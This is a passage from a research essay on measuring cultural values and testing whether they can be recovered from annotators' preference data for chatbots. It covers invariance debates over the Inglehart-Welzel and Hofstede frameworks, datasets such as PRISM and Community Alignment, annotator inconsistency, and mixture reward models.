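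- **Equality:** rejecting the claims that education matters more for boys, that men should have priority for scarce jobs, and that men make better political leaders
- **Voice:** giving priority to free speech, to a say in government decisions, and to a say at work and in the community

*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) examined these items in each of ten cultural zones. In every zone, at least one item had a loading that was negative, statistically insignificant or below 0.3, a common minimum. The index therefore lacked even configural invariance, the weakest form of measurement invariance. Sokolov found such differences even between the zones that contain the most developed countries, so the problem isn't limited to comparisons between rich and poor countries.

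Choice was the exception, meeting the stricter requirements across all the countries in the survey under a method that tolerates small differences between countries. Across countries, choice alone correlated with an index of effective democracy almost as strongly as all 12 items did (0.81 against 0.83). Anyone who wants to compare annotators from several countries would therefore do better to use the choice items, which ask about divorce, abortion and homosexuality, than the full 12-item index.

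### Prediction or internal agreement

Welzel and Inglehart replied to their critics in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They accept that the items correlate only weakly among individuals, but argue that this doesn't matter for an index of societies, because individual answers contain a lot of random error that largely cancels out in a national average. They also take the averages' predictive power as evidence that the measures capture something real. In Sokolov's summary of their case, the measures explain 60% to 80% of the variation in dozens of indicators of development, cultural heritage and institutional performance across some 100 countries.

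They also argue that the critics misunderstand what kind of measure the index is. In a reflective measure, an underlying trait causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative measure, the items define the total. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives the example of alcohol consumption, where we can add up someone's units of beer and wine without expecting beer drinkers to drink more wine. If emancipative values work this way, two countries can reach the same total with different answers. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, calls this "compositional substitutability" and considers measures equivalent whenever they produce the same outcomes.

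Sokolov doubts that the index is formative. If the next survey left out one of the index's four components, researchers would probably estimate the missing scores from the other three, which makes sense only if all four are signs of the same thing. They would not estimate a country's wine consumption from its beer consumption, for example.

Sokolov's other objection is that averaging removes only some kinds of error. We can write a person's answer as

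answer = true attitude + country error + individual error

The individual errors cancel out over thousands of people, but the country error is the same for everyone in the country and stays in the average. The country error might come from a poor translation or a local habit of answering. Suppose people in two countries are equally favourable to an idea, with a true average of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. If people in the first country prefer extreme answers and people in the second avoid them, the observed averages could be close to 4 in the first and 3 in the second. Such habits affect many items at once, so they also inflate the correlations between national averages. In Sokolov's simulation, this could make a correlation twice as large at the country level as at the individual level. The effect was much smaller in a check on real data, where adjusting choice for measurement error changed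 its correlation with willingness to fight for one's country from −0.50 to −0.44.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, then argued that the tests are misleading. When nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest answer on a survey scale, there is little variation left to correlate. With yes-or-no questions, for example, if 40% of people in one country accept homosexuality and 50% accept divorce, the correlation between the two answers can be as high as 0.82. If the shares in another country are 2% and 30%, it cannot exceed 0.22, even if everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. The items would look less closely related in the second country even if people in both countries understood them the same way. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed invariance test doesn't show that people understand the questions differently. They add that such failures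 don't affect how well the index predicts other variables.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) answered in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already deal with end points. These models treat each answer as a rough report of a position on a continuous scale and estimate the correlations on that scale. Sokolov had used such an estimator and the index still failed, so the end points are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Meuleman and colleagues also think that prediction cannot replace an invariance test, because a correlation between national scores means little unless the scores are comparable. Fischer and colleagues support this in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias* (2022), using simulations and the choice items to show that a biased measure can still have the expected correlations.

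Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert held to their position in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). They treat the predictions as the validation, whereas defenders of invariance testing count predictions only after a researcher has shown that the items relate to the underlying value in the same way in each country.

Bratt tested how much the choice matters in practice, using items on social and political trust from 546,954 respondents in 39 European countries. Simple national averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores that allowed for differences between countries in how the items worked, although the averages made the results look more precise than they were. This supports Welzel's side for rough comparisons of countries. However, the result may not carry over to emancipative values, which lack the sound structure of the trust items.

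The dispute is about scores for countries, but an analyst of preference data needs scores for individuals, and there the two sides are much closer. The critics say the items don't form the same scale everywhere, and Welzel and Inglehart say their constructs may "entirely lack convergence at the individual level" and still be useful. Substitutability is also a poor principle for annotators. Someone who scores high on choice and low on voice may have the same total as someone with the opposite profile, but the two would probably disagree about a chatbot's answer on abortion. Neither side gives much reason to expect a single emancipative dimension in annotators' choices.

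### Hofstede's dimensions

Hofstede's original data came from IBM, which surveyed its employees' attitudes in 72 countries between 1968 and 1973. He kept the 40 countries with at least 50 respondents. He derived four dimensions from items he selected after the survey, because IBM had not designed the questionnaire to study national values. Long-term orientation came later, from a survey that Asian researchers designed to offset possible Western bias, and indulgence came from the World Values Survey.

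| Dimension | What a high score is supposed to mean |
|---|---|
| Individualism | People are expected to look after themselves and their immediate families |
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept inequality of power |
| Masculinity | Society prefers achievement, assertiveness and material success to care and cooperation |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People are uncomfortable with uncertain and ambiguous situations |
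| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and preparation for the future |
| Indulgence | People are free to enjoy life and have fun |

In *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002), Brendan McSweeney objected that Hofstede had assumed, without demonstrating it, that everyone in a country shares a single national culture. Unless they do, the staff of one company can't represent the country. Hofstede defended the narrow sample as an advantage, because IBM employees in different countries had similar jobs and education, so differences between them were more likely to reflect nationality. That is a reasonable argument for comparing IBM staff across countries, but it doesn't make them typical of their countries.

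Hofstede's labels were another weak point. Critics whom Beugelsdijk and Welzel cite noted that the collectivist end of the individualism scale used items about training, working conditions and using one's skills, which have little to do with loyalty to a group. Hofstede had at first called that end "company orientation". Researchers who name clusters of annotators could easily mislabel them in the same way, since they also choose a label after seeing which items go together.

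### Low reliability in the later questionnaires

Hofstede published a questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, to let others measure his dimensions. Paul Spector, Cary Cooper and Kate Sparks tried the 1994 version in 23 countries and reported in 2001 that the items within each scale generally correlated poorly. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) describes the debate that followed. Hofstede replied that the country scores were known to be valid, so the scales had to be reliable, and suggested that poorly matched samples had caused the low correlations. Spector and Cooper then controlled for the samples' demographics and found no improvement.

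Gerlach and Eriksson tested three scales from the 2013 version on 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students. Each scale has four items. The individualism score, for example, is higher where people attach more importance to personal time and interesting work, and less to job security and a job that family and friends respect. Gerlach and Eriksson calculated Cronbach's alpha, the usual estimate of reliability, from the national averages. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r,

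alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The third column of the table gives the average correlation between items, calculated from each scale's alpha. A scale with four items needs an average correlation of 0.37 to reach the conventional minimum alpha of 0.70.

| Scale | Alpha | Average correlation between items | Correlation with Hofstede's published country scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
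| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The individualism items were practically unrelated, and the power distance items tended to move in opposite directions. Restricting the sample to female students aged 18 to 28, to get closer to Hofstede's matched groups, helped only a little. The use of students does not seem to explain these results either, because the students' national averages on a separate measure of autonomy values correlated at 0.65 with those from the World Values Survey.

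These results are stronger evidence against the 2013 questionnaire than against the original country scores. Hofstede had reported alphas of 0.77 for individualism and 0.84 for power distance in the IBM data, although selecting the items afterwards may have raised them. Only one of the four current power distance items resembles an original one, and that item correlated best with the published scores (0.54). In a meta-analysis that included studies with other questionnaires, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2012) found that replications matched Hofstede's scores fairly well, but less well as time passed. Gerlach and Eriksson point out that failed replications may have been harder to publish, which would make the match look better than it is.

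### From six dimensions to two or three

Michael Minkov, who had worked with Hofstede on the later versions of the model, revised it in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2018), using new survey data from nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. Individualism held up well, but power distance turned out to be one aspect of it, and neither uncertainty avoidance nor masculinity formed a coherent dimension. Minkov redefined long-term orientation as flexibility versus "monumentalism", roughly a humble and adaptable view of oneself versus a proud and fixed one. That left individualism and flexibility as the model's two dimensions. A later test by Minkov and Anneli Kaasa across 47 countries again failed to replicate masculinity and uncertainty avoidance.

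Beugelsdijk and Welzel approached the problem with existing data from 495,011 people in 110 countries. They first ran a factor analysis on Hofstede's own scores for 62 countries, and found that individualism and power distance were opposite ends of one factor, as were long-term orientation and indulgence. They then went through 237 attitude questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, looking for items whose national averages correlated at 0.5 or more with one of Hofstede's four original dimensions. After they dropped items with poor coverage and added five that Hofstede had used for the two later dimensions, 15 remained. Three factors explained 72% of the variation between countries in these items:

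- **Collectivism–individualism** includes the acceptance of abortion and homosexuality, and whether people live to make their parents proud. It replaces individualism and power distance.
- **Duty–joy** includes happiness, leisure and a sense of control over one's life. It is close to indulgence.
- **Distrust–trust** includes trust in other people and confidence in politics and the courts. It takes the place of uncertainty avoidance.

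The first two scales had alphas of 0.87 and 0.77. A four-item version of the third had an alpha of 0.75, though Beugelsdijk and Welzel then dropped one of its items to cover more countries. These alphas are far higher than those of Hofstede's current questionnaire. We shouldn't read too much into the scales' resemblance to Hofstede's dimensions, because Beugelsdijk and Welzel chose many of the items for that resemblance. The loss of the masculinity dimension is more informative, since only two of the 15 items correlated with it, both weakly.

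Beugelsdijk and Welzel use Inglehart's theory to explain how these scores change. Inglehart held that people who grow up in security give more weight to freedom, so values should shift as younger generations replace older ones. Beugelsdijk and Welzel found this pattern for individualism and joy but not for trust. About half of the variation between countries was specific to each country, and neither development nor generational change explained it.

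Minkov's model and Beugelsdijk and Welzel's agree most closely on individualism, which Beugelsdijk and Welzel also find in every major framework for comparing cultures. That makes individualism the strongest candidate in this literature for a dimension that preference clusters might recover. But both revisions describe national averages.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between the individuals in them. In an invented example, three people in each of three countries receive scores from 0 to 10 for secular-rational values and for self-expression values.

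| Country | Secular-rational scores | Self-expression scores | Country averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 and 5 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | 8 and 8 |

Each person's scores are in the same position in both columns, so the first person in country A scores 1 on secular-rational values and 3 on self-expression. Across the three countries, the correlation between the averages is +1, so a more secular country always has a higher average on self-expression. Within each country the correlation is −1, so a more secular person always scores lower on self-expression. Someone who knew only the country averages would expect the more secular of two people from country B to value self-expression more, and would be wrong.

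If these nine people were annotators, an algorithm that worked correctly could find different latent dimensions depending on which of them were included. With all nine, the correlation between the two dimensions is +0.80, and 90% of the variation lies along an axis from "traditional and survival" to "secular and self-expressive". An analyst would probably recognise this as the direction of modernisation on the Inglehart-Welzel map. With only the three annotators from country B, all the variation lies along the opposite diagonal, from "traditional and self-expressive" to "secular and survival", which has no name on the map.

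Real data are rarely this extreme. For emancipative values, the evidence shows correlations that are much weaker among individuals than among countries but do not change sign. People within some countries may well differ along a dimension of individualism or self-expression, but a researcher has to show this with data on individuals. *Ageism Linked to Culture, Not Demographics* notes that Hofstede intended the dimensions as measures of nations, not of individuals.

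A country-level axis may therefore have no counterpart among individual annotators, and its absence from American preference data would not be evidence against the map. Finding the axis in data from several countries would not show that it describes individuals either. Community Alignment covers five countries, and a dimension that mostly separated Indian from French annotators could resemble the traditional versus secular-rational axis even if it reflected some other difference between the two groups, such as language. One way to check is to subtract each country's average from its annotators' scores and see whether the dimension remains.

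## What preference data can reveal about values

A value questionnaire can include direct questions about God, authority or abortion. Preference data contain only choices between the replies annotators were shown, so a value shows up only if the replies differ on it and that difference affects which one annotators choose. The value can separate annotators into clusters only if they also weigh it differently, since a value that everyone rewards equally causes no disagreement.

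A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model shows why the replies have to differ. Let v be a reply's position on a scale from 0 (secular) to 1 (religious), w the weight an annotator gives to that position, and q everything else that makes the reply good. The annotator's score for the reply is wv + q, and the gap between replies A and B is

w(v_A − v_B) + (q_A − q_B)

If the two replies are equally religious, the first term is zero whatever w is, so the choice carries no information about w. Ana and Dan, two of the six invented annotators, chose differently on the bereavement prompt only because just one of the replies was religious.

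Small differences between replies are nearly as uninformative. Suppose Ana's weight is 2, Dan's is −2, and the replies are otherwise equally good. If the replies lie at opposite ends of the scale, Ana picks the more religious one 88% of the time and Dan 12%. If they lie at 0.6 and 0.5, the probabilities are 55% and 45%, or about 11 and 9 times in 20 choices, a difference that could easily be chance.

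### A survey with the values built in

Zhang and colleagues made sure that the replies in their Community Alignment dataset differed. Before collecting it, they surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the dataset's five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw a random 20 of the survey's 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help with a wedding toast.

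Participants chose one of four replies to each prompt, all written by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for replies with different perspectives on a named value dimension, then selected and labelled one reply for each pole and one "balanced" reply. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes (traditional versus secular-rational, and survival versus self-expression). For the rest, it was individualism or views on gender roles. For example, when the prompt asked who the Normans were, the traditional reply described them as "a mighty and noble people", and the secular-rational reply described them as "a historically contingent group of medieval social actors".

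The researchers scored each choice as 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression reply, 0.5 for the balanced reply and 0 for the traditional or survival reply. They averaged each person's scores on each axis, leaving out the prompts where the person had chosen the default. In all five countries, the scores had a single peak near "balanced" and a wide spread. A substantial share of people fell in each of the four quadrants. The scores showed no sign of separate groups, so on this evidence a scale would describe people better than clusters would.

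The researchers built the axes into the replies, so the survey can show that people make different choices when offered a traditional and a secular reply. The researchers didn't test whether an algorithm would discover the axes without help, so the survey isn't evidence that one would.

Even the differences between people are less certain than the spread suggests, because each score is based on few choices. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two axes, or seven per axis if evenly divided. Americans chose the default reply 61% of the time, which leaves about three scored choices per axis. If participants had no leaning and picked at random among the three labelled replies, then with three scored choices each, 37% of them would score above 0.5 on an axis, 37% below and 26% exactly 0.5. The scores would peak at "balanced", and about 14% of people would fall in each quadrant.

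Random choice would thus produce much the same distribution of averages as the one Zhang and colleagues found, so the distribution can't distinguish the two explanations. Checking whether people who choose the traditional reply to one prompt also tend to choose it for others would help distinguish them. An earlier exploratory study provides some separate evidence that the axes matter to people. About 200 participants per country could write the replies they would have preferred, and the researchers found the two Inglehart-Welzel axes particularly useful for telling preferences apart. But the researchers had picked four dimensions to look for in advance, and the samples were small and unrepresentative.

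Some replies also differed in more than values. One prompt asked how many Grammy awards Taylor Swift has. The individualist reply gave a number, but the collectivist reply praised her producers and songwriters without giving one. Someone who avoided the collectivist reply may simply have wanted an answer. The default reply may also have been popular for reasons other than values. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four replies. Most defaults leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, but they were also the plainest answers, so we can't tell from the survey which quality people liked.

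The distributions of scores looked very similar in all five countries, even though Inglehart and Welzel derived their axes from differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political, whereas the World Values Survey covers matters such as religion and abortion. Noisy scores would also make countries look alike. Either way, an axis that separates countries in a survey may not separate them in chatbot preferences.

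### When all the replies lean the same way

Developers usually generate the replies they show annotators by asking one or more models the same question several times, relying on chance for variety rather than building in value differences. To see how much variety this yields, Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 models current in early 2025. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply from the survey and decided which side of the axis the answer fell on. On the replies the researchers had labelled, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the axis.

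In English, the models' average scores fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Only 41% of the participants' scores matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both axes. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. If part of the spread in human scores is noise, the 41% understates how well the models matched people, but the models' similarity to one another doesn't depend on the human scores.

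The important measure for preference data is coverage, the share of candidate sets that contain at least one reply on a given side of an axis. With ordinary sampling and four replies per set, coverage averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. In the other sets, annotators who wanted a traditional or survival reply had none to choose.

We can estimate how rare such replies are. If each reply independently has a probability p of being traditional, the probability that a set of four contains at least one is

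1 − (1 − p)⁴

This equals 15% when p is about 4%. At that rate, raising coverage to 60% would take about 23 replies per set, far more than anyone could reasonably ask an annotator to read. The estimate is rough, because some prompts invite traditional answers much more than others. Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word, and found that raising it did not reliably bring in more values. A higher temperature can change a reply's wording without changing the values it expresses.

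Their solution was negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write all four replies together and to have them represent "diverse values", without naming tradition, survival or any other specific value. Average coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. The replies also varied more in small talk. When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, four ordinary replies from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the negatively correlated set, one reply suggested spending five minutes on the task first, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

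### Why PRISM taught models so little about these axes

PRISM should be a good place to look for values, since many of its conversations were about values or controversies and its opening replies came from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this was enough for models to learn a value by replacing the human annotators with a judge, again GPT-4o, that always chose the reply expressing more of one target value. This removed human inconsistency, so if models still couldn't learn the value, the candidate replies would be the likely cause.

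They prepared three versions of the data by pairing PRISM's opening prompts with ordinary replies from a single model, PRISM's original replies, or negatively correlated replies from a single model. They then tried four ways of teaching two Llama models the judge's preferences, ranging from showing the model ten example choices to reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for the larger model with direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on pairs of chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge found more of the target value in the trained model's answer than in the original model's. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50%.

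| Target value | Ordinary replies, one model | PRISM's replies, 21 models | Negatively correlated replies, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Training on PRISM's original replies hardly moved the model on the traditional axis and moved it somewhat on the survival axis. Training on more varied replies to the same prompts produced large shifts. The pattern was similar for the other methods, although one combination (the smaller model, shown ten examples of survival choices) did slightly better with PRISM's replies. When replies barely differ in a value, the judge often has to call a tie, which the experiment breaks at random, so much of the resulting data is arbitrary.

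The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so its errors make the percentages a poor guide to how traditional the trained models became, but they don't explain the gap between the columns. A more serious limitation for our question is that teaching a chatbot differs from grouping annotators. A chatbot needs examples of traditional answers to imitate, whereas a clustering algorithm needs only replies that differ enough to divide people. The result makes it likely that PRISM holds little information about these axes, but a clustering algorithm might still find them.

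The number of choices per person adds to the difficulty. The median PRISM annotator judged 19 candidate sets. If the 15% coverage from the everyday prompts held for PRISM, about three of those sets would include a traditional reply, though the true figure may be higher because PRISM's prompts were more often about values. The median annotator in Community Alignment judged 67 sets, and at 60% coverage about 40 of them would include a traditional reply.

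Zhang and colleagues generated most of the replies in Community Alignment with negatively correlated sampling, using an instruction that asked for diverse values without naming any. The first set of replies in each conversation has three generated this way and one default, and later sets have four generated this way. Because the instruction named no values, an algorithm that found a traditional axis in the data would not simply be returning the researchers' own labels, which makes the dataset a fairer test of unaided discovery than the survey. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, so researchers can check whether they picked those replies for their values.

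Its range of replies is still limited. Llama 3.3 determined what counts as diverse, so a value that the model rarely associates with a question will rarely appear. The researchers also told the model to avoid politics, health and human rights when it drafted the shared prompts, which many annotators judged. Annotators could raise religion, family or politics in their own prompts, but other annotators didn't judge the same replies. Methods that compare people's choices on identical items therefore have the least data on the topics where values probably matter most.

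### Data made from value surveys

Another way to get varied replies is to start with a value survey and have a language model write the preference data. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did this with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines recent rounds of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept only questions about what people ought to do or value, such as how to rank family and leisure. A model received a respondent's demographic details and answers to a group of related questions. It then invented a realistic request to a chatbot, a reply the respondent would supposedly prefer and one they would supposedly reject. This produced about 500,000 such triplets.

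To check that the conversion had preserved people's values, Agarwal and colleagues averaged the difference between preferred and rejected replies for each simulated person and trained a classifier to predict the person's country from the result. With five countries, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 89% using the original survey answers and 20% by chance. This is good evidence that the conversion kept much of the information in the survey. However, the respondents never saw the replies. An algorithm that found a traditional-secular axis in these data would be recovering survey answers that the model had received as input. Some of the country differences might also come from the model's associations with, say, elderly Japanese men, since its input included each respondent's demographics.

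*EVALUESTEER* builds the value axes into its data even more directly. GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies that took opposite sides on statements from the World Values Survey, then rewrote each reply in 16 styles. The researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 picked the intended reply every time when given the relevant value and style. This filter removes the ambiguity that makes human choices hard to interpret. The benchmark can test whether a reward model follows a stated value profile, but it cannot show how many people choose replies based on their values, or how often they do.

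Data such as *PLURAL*, in which the values are known to be present, can still be useful for testing a method. An algorithm that cannot find the values there is unlikely to find them in human choices, where the signal is weaker and mixed with other tastes. Success would show only that the algorithm works when values drive every choice.

The *EVALUESTEER* results are also a reason to worry about those other tastes, because when one reply matched a user's values and the other matched their preferred style, the reward models and AI judges tended to follow style. Without any information about the user, the reward models favoured secular, long and confident replies. These models dated from 2025 or earlier and judged artificial pairs, so we need evidence from human annotators to know whether they do the same.

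### What people say matters and what they reward

Participants in PRISM stated their priorities before they rated any replies. On a scale from 0 to 100, they said how important it was that a model be factual, helpful, fluent, creative and safe, represent diverse viewpoints, and reflect their own values or culture. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared these priorities with 29,347 of the participants' first-turn ratings. They compared each rating only with the same person's other ratings for the same prompt, so differences between prompts, or between generous and harsh raters, could not affect the results.

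Participants gave "reflects my values" the lowest average importance of the seven attributes, at 54. The other averages ranged from 70 for creativity to 90 for helpfulness. Participants also disagreed about it more than about any other attribute, so apparently only some people care much whether a chatbot shares their outlook. These ratings describe priorities for chatbots, though, so someone with deep religious convictions could sensibly give this attribute a low score because they only want help with a spreadsheet.

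The researchers measured 12 features of each reply's text. Seven stood in for the attributes in the survey, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which included length and formatting. The researchers estimated the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, holding constant the other features, the model that wrote the reply and the reply's position on the screen.

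| Feature of the reply | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, as fluency | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, even though the models in PRISM were told to keep replies short, which limited how much length could vary. Its weight was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. These associations don't prove that people reward length for its own sake. Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, and longer replies may really contain more facts and views. All 12 features, together with the model and the position, explained about a quarter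 of the variation in ratings within conversations. Values may explain some of the rest, but much of it could be noise.

Chen and colleagues measured the attributes in three ways, and whether people's priorities matched their ratings depended on the measure. They expressed each priority relative to the person's other priorities, much as researchers centre Schwartz scores. In the table below, the effect is the average number of extra rating points when both the attribute and the person's priority for it rise by one standard deviation.

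| Measure | How it works | Effect of priority |
|---|---|---|
| Text stand-in | Uses one feature of the reply, such as cautionary phrases for safety | 0.00 |
| Weighted text features | Combines all 12 features according to how well they predict how people perceive the attribute | 0.33 |
| Model profile | Uses other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the reply | 0.85 |

According to these results, people who put safety above most other attributes, for example, don't give higher ratings to replies with more cautionary phrases, but they do tend to favour replies from models that other people consider safe. This link between people's priorities and the models' profiles largely disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, so it isn't only a general liking for good models. An analyst who had used only text measures, such as the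 number of cautionary phrases, would have concluded that stated priorities are unrelated to ratings.

The model profiles average over many raters, which makes them more reliable than a measure of a single reply and could explain some of their advantage. They were also very similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models. The 0.85 points is small compared with the 5.56 for length. The difference between the text stand-ins and the profiles was statistically clear, but the weighted text features were not clearly different from either.

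Participants were more revealing when they wrote about specific features. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more weight. Their relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict this weight, but people who said it was important in absolute terms that a chatbot reflect their values rewarded length less. This link was unexpected and needs replication. If it is real, an algorithm could group annotators by their taste for long answers, and the groups would still correlate with answers to a question about values. A correlation with a questionnaire therefore doesn't establish that a cluster is about values. Researchers would also have to check whether the correlation remains after accounting for length and formatting.

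### Choices without a settled preference

An annotator who chooses between two replies may find both acceptable, so the choice may not reflect a preference for either a value or a style. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts at least two replies won majority approval. For example, when asked when Malaysia became independent, an annotator could accept both 1957, when Malaya did, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

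Chua and colleagues read the 79% as a sign of coexisting cultural perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of all replies, and random acceptance at that rate would have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-approved replies. The figure therefore mostly reflects how readily people accepted replies. This readiness still makes it harder to infer values from forced choices, because people who find two replies acceptable may choose between them based on a minor difference in tone.

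People may also have no preference until someone asks for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply a finding from opinion research to preference data. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference contains some information about the person, but it may change with the wording or setting.

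They looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM by finding cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 such pairs, 136 (20%) had ratings that differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator had rated the same response to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

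We can't estimate how common non-attitudes are from these 44 cases, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the rating format, since PRISM participants rated replies side by side and the score for a greeting could depend on what appeared next to it. All the inconsistent ratings of generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, while those of value-laden content were mostly constructed preferences. An analyst looking for values could drop the greetings without losing much but would need the ratings of value-laden replies, so their instability is a problem.

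The strongest numerical evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. About 17% of these ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

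Annotators with below-median inconsistency also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistent choices but treats the errors as random, whereas here they seem to push verdicts towards leniency.

The verdicts after filtering are not necessarily right. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and severity may partly be a product of the scale. Removing inconsistent annotators could then remove lenient people whose views are genuine. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency,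 so it would be hard to predict who is inconsistent without repeating questions. A clustering algorithm could group inconsistent annotators together because of their lower harm ratings, and an analyst could then mistake their inconsistency for permissiveness.

Repeating questions can't show whether annotators interpret them the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could answer with perfect consistency while judging a different quality, which is a failure of measurement invariance. The annotators would form stable clusters based on how they understood the instructions, even though they might well hold the same values.

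## How groups and dimensions are extracted from preference data

Researchers have at least seven ways to break preference data into parts, but only some of them describe people. An algorithm that receives the annotator's identity with each choice can group annotators or place them on scales. Without identities, it can only describe how the replies differ and which kinds people tend to choose. Researchers often call both results "human preferences", so readers can easily mistake a list of reply types for a list of types of people.

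| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what names the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of reward models | Choices with annotator identities | Groups of annotators | Researchers |
| Latent-variable and ideal-point models | Choices with annotator identities | A position for each annotator | Researchers |
| Low-rank reward models | Choices with annotator identities | Personal weights on shared scores | Researchers |
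| Value profiles | Ratings with annotator identities | Groups of annotators, each with a written description | A language model |
| Principal component analysis | Chosen and rejected replies | Directions in which replies differ | Benchmark scores |
| Sparse autoencoders | Pairs of replies | Features of replies | A language model |
| Preference categories | Chosen and rejected replies | A list of reasons for choosing | A language model |

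### Mixtures of reward models

A mixture model assumes that annotators belong to K groups, each with its own reward model. Researchers don't know at the start which annotators belong to which group, and they can't fit the groups' reward models without this information. Expectation-maximization (EM) solves this problem by starting with K rough reward models and repeating two steps.

- **Assignment:** For annotator i and group k, multiply together the probabilities that the group's reward model gives to each choice the annotator made. Call the product L_ik, and let π_k be the group's share of all annotators. The probability that the annotator belongs to the group is then

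γ_ik = π_k L_ik / (π_1 L_i1 + … + π_K L_iK)

- **Update:** Set each group's share to the average of its γ_ik over all annotators. Then retrain each group's reward model on everyone's choices, giving annotator i's choices the weight γ_ik.

Suppose we run EM on the six invented annotators with two groups of equal size. At the start, group 1 picks the religious reply 80% of the time and group 2 picks it 20% of the time, while both pick the long reply two-thirds of the time. Carla chose two religious replies and two short ones. Both groups are equally likely to pick short replies, so only her religious choices affect the odds that she belongs to group 1, which are 0.8² to 0.2², or 16 to 1. Her γ for group 1 is 0.94, and so are Ana's and Ben's. After the update, group 1 picks the religious reply 94% of the time, and in the next round Carla's γ rises to 0.996. The two groups soon separate the annotators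 who prefer religious replies from those who don't.

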